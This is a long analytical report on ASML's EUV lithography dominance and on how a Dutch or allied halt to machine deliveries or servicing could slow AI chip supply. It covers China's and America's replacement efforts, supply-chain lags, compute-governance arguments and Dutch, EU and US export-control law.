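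Gigaphoton stopped because it had no customer, after it had solved a large part of the technical problem. Dylan cites estimates that developing EUV cost tens of billions of dollars. Few companies buy the machines, so a second supplier would have had trouble recovering its investment. That difficulty protects ASML much better from commercial rivals than from a superpower, which could pay for a domestic machine without expecting a profit.

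### What ASML depends on

ASML designs the whole machine and puts it together, but it needs a long list of things from elsewhere, many of them American:

- **The light source.** Cymer builds it in San Diego from more than 450,000 components, with lasers from Trumpf.
- **The mirrors.** Zeiss is the only company that makes them for EUV machines.
- **Patents.** ASML builds its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.
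- **American research sites.** The former Silicon Valley Group campus in Wilton, Connecticut, is ASML's largest research base outside Europe. HMI, an ASML company in San Jose, develops the tools that find defects on wafers.
- **Chips and software.** The machines contain chips that American companies designed with American software.
- **Other precision parts.** Casteels lists suppliers in the United States, Japan and Taiwan.

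ASML itself contributes a great deal of knowledge that nobody has fully written down. Its engineers work alongside the machines in customers' fabs, and they can learn some tasks, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source, only by experience. A rival with a complete set of drawings would still have to acquire these skills.

These dependencies matter for a Dutch threat because they give the US government a legal claim over machines built in the Netherlands, and because they mean the United States already has part of what it would need to build its own. The Netherlands also could not keep supplying the machines if light sources stopped arriving from San Diego.

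### Sales, prices and capacity

The AI boom has made ASML's customers want more machines than it can build. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports record sales of €11.7 billion and net income of €4.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) puts profit a year earlier at €2.1 billion. ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the whole year.

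EUV machines make up a small number of very expensive sales. Reuters gives a price of about $250 million each. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites a price of more than $200 million for the most advanced EUV systems and nearly $90 million for a DUV immersion machine. In its report for the second quarter, ASML (2026) gave its capacity for the year and its plans to expand, which work out roughly as follows:

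| Machines per year | 2026 capacity | 2027 plan (+30%) | 2028, under study (+30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, low *NA* | 65 | 85 | 110 |
| DUV immersion | 130 | 170 | 220 |

In October, ASML announced that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking for ways to add more than the extra 30 per cent planned for 2028. The July report gives no figure for the order backlog, though it calls order intake "extremely strong". Some customers have already expressed interest in machines for 2029 and 2030. These are not firm orders, and Nordqvist notes that customers can still change their forecasts before ASML delivers the machines.

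Besides selling new machines, ASML services and upgrades the ones its customers already have. This work earned it €3.29 billion in the third quarter, more than 25% of its sales. Upgrades let a fab print more wafers without buying another machine.

Almost all of ASML's customers are in Asia and the United States, and the largest is TSMC. Europe accounted for less than 1 per cent of ASML's revenue of more than €32 billion in 2025, according to Casteels. China's importance has fallen quickly. In 2024, it bought 70 per cent of ASML's DUV immersion machines, according to Dylan. Its share of ASML's sales of new and used systems was 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 14 per cent in the second. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, so a Dutch decision to withhold them would hit Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

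### China's machines

China has the strongest reason to replace ASML and has gone furthest in trying. It is developing both EUV and DUV immersion machines, and the DUV immersion machines are much closer to production.

In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, began to mass-produce immersion machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five went to fabs for testing, and the plan is to build roughly 20 in 2027. The news surprised investors, and ASML's shares fell more than 7 per cent in a day. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make these machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

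That forecast may still prove right, because five machines in testing are far from commercial scale. ASML can build 130 a year, and its customers know that the machines work. The Chinese effort also still relies on foreign parts. The flagship Chinese machine uses Zeiss projection lenses, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses come from second-hand machines, their supply limits how many machines China can build. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion lithography needs.

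EUV is a much harder problem. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and used parts salvaged from older ASML machines or bought through intermediaries. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, mainly because the team could not get mirrors as good as those from Zeiss. In October 2026, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

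China may also have a complete ASML machine to study. Casteels reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML in July that one might have reached the country. ASML denied this, saying it can account for every installed machine through remote monitoring.

The same month as Yu's statement, a start-up called Langdao Silex demonstrated an EUV light source of just over 15 watts, made with 90 per cent Chinese components. The company expects to need another three to five years to commercialise the source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's source is more than 30 times as powerful. If output were proportional to power, a machine that prints 220 wafers an hour with 500 watts would print about seven with 15 watts. ASML is also developing a 1,000-watt source that will hit 100,000 droplets a second with three laser pulses each, according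 to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*. A Chinese machine that matched today's best would probably be behind ASML's newest machines by the time it reached a fab.

### American and Japanese alternatives

Most of the American projects would replace part of ASML's machine and still need the rest. The best known is xLight, a start-up that wants to produce EUV light with a free-electron laser. The laser uses a particle accelerator to bring electrons close to the speed of light, then sends them through magnets that make them wiggle and emit light. It needs no tin droplets and could be much more powerful than ASML's source. The US government has promised xLight money under a preliminary agreement. TrendForce reports that the company is working with national laboratories on a prototype that could connect to machines from ASML or other manufacturers. xLight plans to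 move from prototypes to its first production units by 2030.

TrendForce's *Musk Signals Interest in FEL-EUV for Terafab* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has shown interest in the same technology for Terafab, his planned chip factory. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is testing a more efficient laser for hitting the tin droplets. If any of these projects succeeds, ASML's machines could improve and the United States could gain more influence over them, but a chip factory would still need Zeiss's mirrors and ASML's stages and software.

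Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, is trying to replace the whole machine with one that prints using X-rays from a particle accelerator. In 2025 it published images of very fine patterns it had printed. The images are promising, but a fab also needs a machine that prints hundreds of wafers an hour, aligns dozens of layers and runs for months with few breakdowns. ASML's engineers spent most of their time on EUV getting from images like these to a production machine.

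Canon, which has given up on EUV, offers nanoimprint lithography, in which a machine presses a stamp into a soft coating on the wafer instead of projecting a pattern with light. The wavelength of light therefore doesn't limit how fine the pattern can be, and the machine needs no EUV light source or mirrors. But the stamp has to touch the wafer every time, and its features wear down or pick up dirt that spoils the next chips. Dylan reports that Canon has not solved the wear problem despite years of investment, and that analysts do not expect nanoimprint to replace EUV for the most advanced chips soon. Researchers have also tried writing patterns with many electron beams at once and using materials that arrange themselves into patterns, but Dylan notes that these methods face difficulties too.

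### Could a superpower replace ASML in "a handful of years"?

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts this for superpowers that lose their foreign suppliers. If the phrase means about five years, three of these six forecasts for China fit the prediction and three point to a longer wait:

| Who expects it | What China would achieve | When |
|---|---|---|
| The government's goal, reported by Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
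| People close to the project, cited by Reuters | The same | 2030 |
| The Swiss bank UBS, cited by TrendForce | EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 |
| UBS | Immersion DUV in high-volume production | 2028 to 2031 |
| AI Futures Project | Immersion DUV on a commercial scale | Mid-2030s |
| James | A viable DUV machine for 7-nanometre chips | 2038 |

Forecasts of China's progress in EUV lithography disagree partly because they predict different milestones. A team can make a few working chips on a prototype long before a factory can produce dozens of reliable machines a year. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with its EUV machines weren't commercially available until 2019. UBS compares China's current abilities with ASML's in about 2004, roughly 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV systems. At ASML's pace, China would reach mass production in about 2041, and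 at twice that pace in about 2034.

China could well develop EUV machines faster than ASML did. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who now works as an analyst, told Reuters that China has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV is possible. It can also hire people who have built the machines and skip approaches that failed. But ASML had the world's best suppliers working with it from the start, and China has to replace many of them at once. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years", though he has an interest in customers and investors believing this. The surprise over DUV immersion is a reason not to trust the longest forecasts too much.

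AI might shorten the work. The race model assumes AI that can do research by itself, and such AI could help to design a light source or work out how to correct errors in a mirror. It could do less to shorten the months it takes to make each mirror or the time needed to test whether a machine keeps running in a fab. The evidence suggests that China might make its first EUV chips in about five years, and will probably need closer to ten to make EUV machines in useful numbers.

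The United States would start from a better position. It has Cymer's light source, ASML's research sites and many engineers who know the machines, and it might persuade or force ASML's American operations to help. The mirrors would be the greatest difficulty. They have held up the Chinese prototype, and only Zeiss, a German company, makes good ones. A Dutch attempt to withhold machines would therefore work for much longer if Germany joined in, and might fail fairly soon if Zeiss continued to supply an American competitor.

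The handful of years needed to replace ASML could begin before the Netherlands withheld any machines. China lost any prospect of buying EUV machines in 2019, so its replacement effort has been under way for years and a new Dutch ban would hardly change it. The United States has little reason to pay for a second EUV industry while ASML keeps delivering. A Dutch threat would give it that reason, and American engineers could start work as soon as Washington took the threat seriously, perhaps long before the Netherlands carried it out.

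## How fast a halt in ASML's deliveries or servicing would slow AI

A superpower would need years to replace ASML, but a halt would also take time to slow AI. If ASML stopped shipping EUV machines tomorrow, AI companies would keep receiving more chips each month for over a year, because the machines that make those chips are already in fabs or on their way. Withdrawing ASML's engineers would take effect much sooner, and switching off the machines sooner still.

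### From machine to model

ASML builds each EUV machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes, then reassembles and retests it. Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a podcast interview in March 2026 that this takes "many, many months". *Inside ASML*, the Dutch Investors' account of a company tour, gives 6 to 12 months from order to final installation.

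The fab then has to qualify the machine, which means adjusting it and the steps around it until enough of the chips work. For example, TSMC had completed the building for its second Arizona fab and was installing equipment in October 2026, according to Zhang's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's earnings call that month. Volume production was due to start in the third quarter of 2027, 9 to 11 months after the call.

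A 3-nanometre wafer also usually spends 10 to 15 weeks in the fab. By Patel's figures, it goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, around 20 of them with EUV. Each round usually takes a day to a day and a half. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and money going into AI, estimates in its *Methodology* that another 8 to 14 weeks pass between the finished wafer and the sale of the chip. Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, takes up most of that time.

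| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Installing and qualifying the machine | 9 to 12 months |
| Making the wafer | 10 to 15 weeks |
| Packaging, testing and selling the chip | 8 to 14 weeks |
| Building the data centre | 8 to 12 months, but usually alongside the other steps |
| Training and testing a model | 3 to 6 months |

The data-centre figure comes from Patel, though Amazon has built one in eight months. AI companies rarely publish how long their training runs take, so the last row gives only a typical range.

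Together these steps take between 16 months and two years. If ASML stopped deliveries at the start of 2027, chip supplies would begin to fall behind in the first half of 2028. The first model trained on fewer chips than planned would appear between mid-2028 and early 2029. Even then, chip output would still be growing, but more slowly.

### Withholding machines, engineers and parts

Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in March 2026, by Patel's count, and expected about 70 more during the year. A ban on new machines would stop that number from growing, but to freeze capacity, a government would also have to ban ASML's upgrades to existing machines.

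A service ban would reduce chipmaking capacity. EUV machines need constant maintenance, partly because tin from the light source dirties the mirror that collects the light. The Dutch Investors report that EUV machines work only 80 to 85 per cent of the time even with ASML's help, compared with over 95 per cent for DUV machines. According to ASML's *Customer Support*, more than 10,000 engineers service more than 5,000 lithography machines of all kinds. One broken machine can also hold up the rest of a fab. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a fab needs complete production lines, so one class of machine is no use if another is missing.

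Nobody has published a good estimate of how long EUV machines would keep working without ASML. People familiar with the machines told Bloomberg in 2024 that they "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts, but did not say how quickly. If, to use an invented rate, a tenth of the working machines broke down each month and nobody could repair them, about half would be out of use after seven months.

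Customers could slow the decline of their machines under a service ban. Some, including TSMC, already do part of the routine maintenance under joint service contracts. Customers could also take parts from broken machines to keep others running, or offer jobs to ASML's local engineers. If they saw a ban coming, they would stockpile parts, so a ban would work best with little warning. That makes it awkward to use in bargaining, because threatening a ban would give customers time to stockpile.

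### The reported off switch

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan (Bloomberg Law, *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan*, 2024; longer version in the Taipei Times, 2024). According to the story, American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. ASML then reassured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down remotely, and the Netherlands ran simulations of an invasion.

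Bloomberg's story relies entirely on unnamed sources. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the American agencies that Bloomberg contacted did not reply. The closest thing to on-the-record confirmation came from Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who told CNN in 2023 that an invasion would make the company's factory "non-operable" but did not mention a remote switch. Later coverage, such as The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024), repeats Bloomberg's story. The entry in an incident database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, consists of press reports and AI-generated summaries of them.

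The claim is plausible because ASML says it can monitor every installed machine remotely, though this doesn't show that it can also control them. Bloomberg's sources did not say whether a shutdown would damage the machine or how long a restart would take.

They were also describing an invasion, in which TSMC would want its machines shut off. If the Dutch government used the switch to slow AI, TSMC would try to keep the machines running, and its engineers could disconnect them from ASML's network. The switch would therefore work best as a surprise, and probably only once, because other customers would disconnect their machines as soon as they heard it had been used. Disconnected machines would still need spare parts, so the service ban might slow AI more in the end.

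Even if every EUV machine stopped on the same day, AI companies would keep receiving new chips for roughly two to five months. Fabs could finish the wafers that had already been through their last EUV step, and packaging plants could work through their stocks.

### How long other customers' capacity could supply AI

If ASML stopped only new deliveries, AI companies could still get more chips by outbidding phone and computer makers for space in the same fabs. Suppose, for illustration, that AI chips use 20 per cent of EUV capacity and their output doubles every year. Once capacity stops growing, AI chip output can grow fivefold before it uses all of that capacity, so doubling would continue for log₂(5), or about 2.3 years. In general, doubling continues for *D* × log₂(1/*s*) years, where *s* is AI's initial share and *D* is the doubling time in years.

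AI's share of advanced chip production has risen fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced logic wafers (those for processors) in 2024 and 2025. However, these companies' newest chips are all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre generation. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from Patel's firm, puts AI's share of that generation's output at just under 60 per cent in 2026 and expects 86 per cent in 2027. Its figures include the ordinary processors and networking chips inside AI servers as well as the AI chips themselves.

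A rough estimate of AI's share of all EUV logic wafers is 34 per cent, which lies between these estimates. By Epoch AI's count, fabs made about 445,000 3-nanometre wafers and 640,000 5-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. The 34 per cent figure assumes that AI takes 60 per cent of the 3-nanometre wafers and about 105,000 of the 5-nanometre wafers, its average quarterly use in 2025.

The doubling time may also be shorter than a year. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every 10 months.

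| AI's share of capacity | If output doubles every 12 months | If it doubles every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (all advanced logic, 2025) | 3.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 20% (the example above) | 2.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 34% (rough estimate, 2026) | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 60% (3-nanometre only, 2026) | 9 months | 7 months |
| 86% (3-nanometre only, 2027) | 3 months | 2 months |

The 34 per cent row is the best guide to a halt that began now. The last two rows show what would happen if AI companies could not move their designs to other generations of technology. Moving them is possible but takes time and money.

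Better chip designs would lengthen these periods. If each wafer yielded 40 per cent more computing power every year, fabs would need only 43 per cent more wafers to double the total, and the 1.6-year period would grow to about three years. After that, each year's new chips would still provide 40 per cent more computing power than the previous year's.

AI companies could also go back to 7-nanometre chips, which fabs can make without EUV. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, belongs to that generation. Patel thinks companies could do this if computing power became valuable enough, but expects a heavy loss of performance. Models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one, so splitting the work among more, weaker chips wastes a lot of time.

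### Memory would probably run short first

Patel's figures imply that memory takes around two-fifths of the EUV exposures needed for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips. That gigawatt requires 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers, which together need about 2 million exposures. The 3-nanometre wafers account for 1.1 million of these, and most of the rest must be for memory.

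AI companies have much less room to take over other customers' supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside an AI processor. The four big chip designers already used over 90 per cent of the world's supply in 2025, according to Epoch AI. More of it has to come from production lines that now make ordinary memory for phones, computers and servers, and high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory to hold the same amount of data.

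Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 per cent fall in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory that AI needs in 2026. Because three units of ordinary memory convert to one unit of high-bandwidth memory, this would yield only about 27 per cent more high-bandwidth memory. An industry that doubles every year would use up that increase in four months.

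Memory is already scarce, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. It reports that customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines. Memory makers have one advantage over TSMC, because they use EUV for only a few layers and could print more layers with DUV at a higher cost. Micron made its memory for AI chips without EUV until recently.

### The damage to other industries

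Reallocating capacity to AI would protect it from a halt by taking that capacity from everyone else who uses advanced chips. In the 34 per cent case, AI keeps doubling for 1.6 years only because phone and computer makers lose all their EUV capacity over that time. In practice, some of them would pay high prices to keep some capacity, but a halt would still make phones and computers scarcer and more expensive well before AI companies ran short of chips.

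This shift has already started without a halt in ASML's deliveries or servicing. Chiam and colleagues call smartphones a possible "release valve" for the shortage. They estimate that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for phones in 2026 to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin processors, if the memory and packaging were available.

Carmakers and medical-device makers mostly use older chips, which fabs print with DUV machines. A halt to EUV deliveries would hardly affect them directly, although some car electronics use EUV-made chips and both industries buy memory chips. A ban on servicing any ASML machine would be far worse for them, because most of the 5,000 machines ASML services are DUV. Production of chips for cars and medical devices could fall within months. A government that wanted to slow AI would have good reason to let DUV servicing continue, even though fabs could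 then fall back on making 7-nanometre AI chips.

### Whether lithography will limit AI anyway

A halt matters more if ASML's machines are the bottleneck for AI, as Patel expects them to be from 2028 or 2029. He argues that power stations, data centres and packaging plants are quicker to build than fabs, and that fabs are easier to expand than ASML's supply of specialised parts. He estimates that one EUV machine makes about 590,000 exposures a year, so a gigawatt of AI chips takes the yearly output of about three and a half machines. Those machines cost $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the finished gigawatt of data-centre capacity.

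Patel expects about 700 EUV machines in the world's fabs by the end of 2030. If they all worked for AI, they could supply 200 gigawatts of chips a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week, which would take about a quarter of that supply. There would therefore be enough machines for one company to carry out a plan of this size, but not for every company that wants to. The 200-gigawatt estimate may be too low, because Patel assumes each machine prints 75 wafers an hour, about a third of what ASML's newest standard machine can print.

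By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that chip production will probably not stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030. It cites an estimate that the industry could by then support a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, while current trends require only 10,000 times. The two views are mostly compatible, because the Safety Report considers the single largest training run, which one company can enlarge by acquiring a bigger share of the world's chips, while Patel is concerned with total supply. ASML's position has moved towards Patel's. Its chief executive told shareholders in April 2026 that it would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, but by October it expected to fall short of demand for two years.

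If the supply of ASML's machines will limit AI even without a halt, the effect of a halt should be compared with the growth that ASML's planned deliveries would allow. The next table compares the two for a halt at the start of 2027. Its figures are illustrative and show the world's stock of AI chips as a multiple of the number made in 2026.

| End of year | Output doubles without limit | ASML delivers as Patel expects | No new EUV machines | All EUV machines stop |
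|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2027 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 2028 | 8 | 7.7 | 7 | 2.4 |
| 2029 | 16 | 12.1 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 2030 | 32 | 17.4 | 13 | 2.4 |

The calculation assumes that AI uses a third of EUV capacity at the start and can take over the rest, that new machines start producing the year after delivery, and that old chips keep working. It leaves out memory shortages, better chip designs and upgrades to the machines.

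A halt to deliveries would cost ASML four years of sales and leave the world with only about 25 per cent fewer AI chips at the end of 2030 than it would otherwise have had. Stopping every ASML machine would leave it with 86 per cent fewer, but would also end the production of advanced phone and computer chips.

### Existing chips and better algorithms

None of these measures affects the AI chips already in data centres. Companies could keep training models on them, and could move chips from serving customers to research. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. If that model can do AI research, it can keep improving algorithms without new chips.

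Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the slowest rate, these improvements would make up for a 25 per cent shortage of chips in about three months, and at the fastest in less than four weeks. Making up for the 86 per cent shortage would take less than two years at the slowest rate and about six months at the fastest.

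These periods are probably too short, because a chip shortage would also slow researchers' testing of new algorithms. But they show that a halt in deliveries alone would have a small effect on AI's abilities by 2030. Barnett thinks governments would also need to restrict some AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months, and a Dutch export ban could not impose such restrictions.

### How the means of restraint expire

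Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, put all large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make these measures harder or impossible, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

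Better algorithms are in the first group, since nobody can make researchers forget a discovery. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 GPUs to train today. If the requirement falls threefold every year, ten GPUs will be enough in a little over eight years. If it falls sixtyfold every year, that will take a little over two years. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 GPUs, but not every office with ten. The dangerous model is also in the first group, because once someone has trained it, other states cannot verify that its owner has deleted every copy.

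Chips are difficult to recover once they have spread. Each year's production adds to the number that governments would have to find, and some chips go to smugglers or to small buyers in many countries. New production is easier to control. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, concludes that governments could feasibly halt it because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the EUV machines. It also concludes that nobody today could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips.

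Barnett calls the concentration of the chip industry an asset that governments should preserve, partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment. A Dutch halt could reduce that concentration if it led the United States to build its own lithography industry, which would give inspectors more factories to watch.

Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. For now, he recommends fairly cheap measures: tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them, and requiring AI companies to report what their models can do. His argument supports keeping the option of a halt open much more strongly than it supports halting immediately.

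The timing is harder for the Netherlands. If Patel is right about the bottleneck, ASML's machines should become more valuable to AI companies towards 2028 and 2029, but by then data centres will also hold several times as many AI chips, and better algorithms will let each chip do more. Because of the lag between delivering a machine and installing the chips it helps make, the Dutch government would have to stop deliveries by the second half of 2028 to reduce the number of chips reaching data centres at the start of 2030.

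## Who can stop an ASML machine from being shipped: Dutch, EU and US rules

To reduce the number of chips reaching data centres by 2030, the Dutch government would need the legal power to stop ASML's deliveries. It clearly has that power for some customers, but for others it would have to rely on laws that nobody has used for this purpose. The US government can also stop many shipments, even though the machines leave from the Netherlands, so each government has something close to a veto. An American licence cannot replace a Dutch one, and if the US forbids a sale, ASML risks American penalties by going ahead with Dutch permission.

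### Four rules and one machine

ASML may need a Dutch export licence to ship an EUV machine from its headquarters in Veldhoven. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled product out of the European Union. ASML applies to an office of Dutch customs, and the trade minister is responsible for the decision. Licences normally last no more than two years, so ASML has to keep applying. The government can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

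The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation determines which products with both civilian and military uses need an export licence. Because the EU is responsible for trade policy, all member states share a common list of these products. Much of the list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on which sensitive goods to control. The member state where the exporter is based decides on each licence, so the European Commission cannot grant or refuse ASML a licence. A member state can also control products that are not on the list, for reasons of public security or human rights.

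The Wassenaar list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes every EUV machine. It also covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, where feature size is calculated using the formula given earlier with *k* fixed at 0.35. For a DUV immersion machine, the formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nanometres, so the list did not cover these machines. The Netherlands later needed its own rule to control them.

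The American de minimis rule extends US export controls to foreign goods if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, which is 25 per cent for most destinations, including China. A hypothetical $90 million machine with $13.5 million of controlled American parts has a share of 15 per cent, so the ordinary rule would not apply to it. If the US government sets the threshold at zero, a single controlled part brings the machine under US controls.

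The US foreign direct product rule can apply even if a machine contains no American parts. It covers goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on American equipment. The US government usually limits the rule to certain products, destinations or customers. In 2020 it used the rule against Huawei, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in Taiwan because TSMC's fabs use American equipment.

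If the machine is going to a Chinese fab, the Dutch government will refuse an export licence, and US rules are also an obstacle. If it is going to TSMC in Taiwan, ASML still needs a Dutch licence, but the US government does not want to stop the sale. The Dutch government has never refused such a shipment because of AI.

### How the controls on China grew

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the sale, and when the licence expired in 2019 the Dutch government did not renew it, so ASML never delivered the machine. The government needed no new law to stop the sale and never had to publish a formal refusal that ASML could challenge.

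On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It also barred American citizens and residents from helping advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. But most DUV immersion machines still came under Dutch law alone, and American equipment makers complained of losing sales that Dutch and Japanese companies could still make.

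The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. In March the Dutch trade minister announced to parliament new controls meant to keep Dutch technology out of undesirable uses such as advanced weapons, avoid strategic dependence on other countries, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. From 1 September 2023, ASML needed a licence to export its more accurate DUV immersion machines. The rule applies to exports to any country outside the EU and does not mention China. The government decides case by case.

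Around the end of 2023, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence under which ASML had been shipping some of these machines to China. ASML said on 1 January 2024 that this affected a small number of customers.

The United States went further than the Dutch rule in October 2023, when it set the de minimis threshold at zero for a group of less accurate immersion machines going to fabs that make advanced chips. The rule had an exception for machines that the exporting country controlled itself. In September 2024 the Netherlands adopted the American limit and began to require its own licence for these machines, so ASML went back to applying to the Dutch government instead of the US government.

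In December 2024 the United States put 140 more organisations on its trade blacklist, most of them Chinese, and extended the foreign direct product rule to a wide range of chipmaking equipment. It exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and several other allies. The Dutch government tightened its own rules again in April 2025, this time for some measuring and inspection equipment.

### Why 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres matter

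The rules sort DUV immersion machines by overlay, which is how far a newly printed layer may be misaligned with the layer below it. The legal test uses a machine's "dedicated chuck overlay", measured when the same machine prints both layers and holds the wafer on the same stage each time. This gives the machine's lowest overlay, because different machines and stages have slightly different errors.

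Accurate alignment matters most when a fab splits one fine pattern into several exposures, as Chinese fabs do to make 7-nanometre chips without EUV. Suppose one machine makes two exposures, each independently off by up to 2.4 nanometres. The typical error between them is 2.4 × √2, or 3.4 nanometres, which is 17 per cent of a line 20 nanometres wide. On a second machine with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres, the error falls to 2.1 nanometres, or 11 per cent of the line. More chips will work on the second machine, although the first can still make some.

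| Overlay of the immersion machine | Examples | Controls before the MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and newer | Dutch licence since September 2023 |
| More than 1.50 nm, up to 2.4 nm | NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i | US zero de minimis rule for advanced fabs since late 2023; Dutch licence since September 2024 |
| More than 2.4 nm | Older immersion machines | No general licence requirement based on overlay |

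The thresholds are a compromise between stopping the production of advanced chips and letting ASML sell machines for ordinary ones. They don't fully achieve either aim, because a fab that accepts more faulty chips can use a less accurate machine for advanced work, and many fabs buy accurate machines to make older kinds of chips. EUV machines are controlled based on their wavelength, regardless of their overlay.

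### Joining Pax Silica while opposing the MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would end most of this case-by-case treatment. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, names ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets. The sponsors want to stop allied companies from selling China products that American companies are barred from selling there. According to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, the House version had 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April.

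On 23 June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington to argue against the bill. While there, he signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and rely less on China. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Netherlands attended the launch in December 2025 but waited to sign until it could do so with European partners. The European Commission joined on the same day. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia were already members.

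The cabinet hoped that signing Pax Silica would help persuade Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that the existing controls on ASML were enough. Signing it did not give Washington any say over Dutch licences, but the MATCH Act would do so for sales to China.

### What the bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would have American officials first list the equipment and Chinese facilities that need controls, and start talks with the allied countries that make such equipment. Those countries would have 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect as the American ones. If a country did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls directly to that country's exports or restrict the American components that its machines need.

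The Senate text covers all DUV immersion machines, whatever their overlay. Several definitions extend it to foreign machines. One sets a zero de minimis threshold, and another covers any product containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, software or equipment. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip, so ASML could not avoid the controls by replacing its American suppliers.

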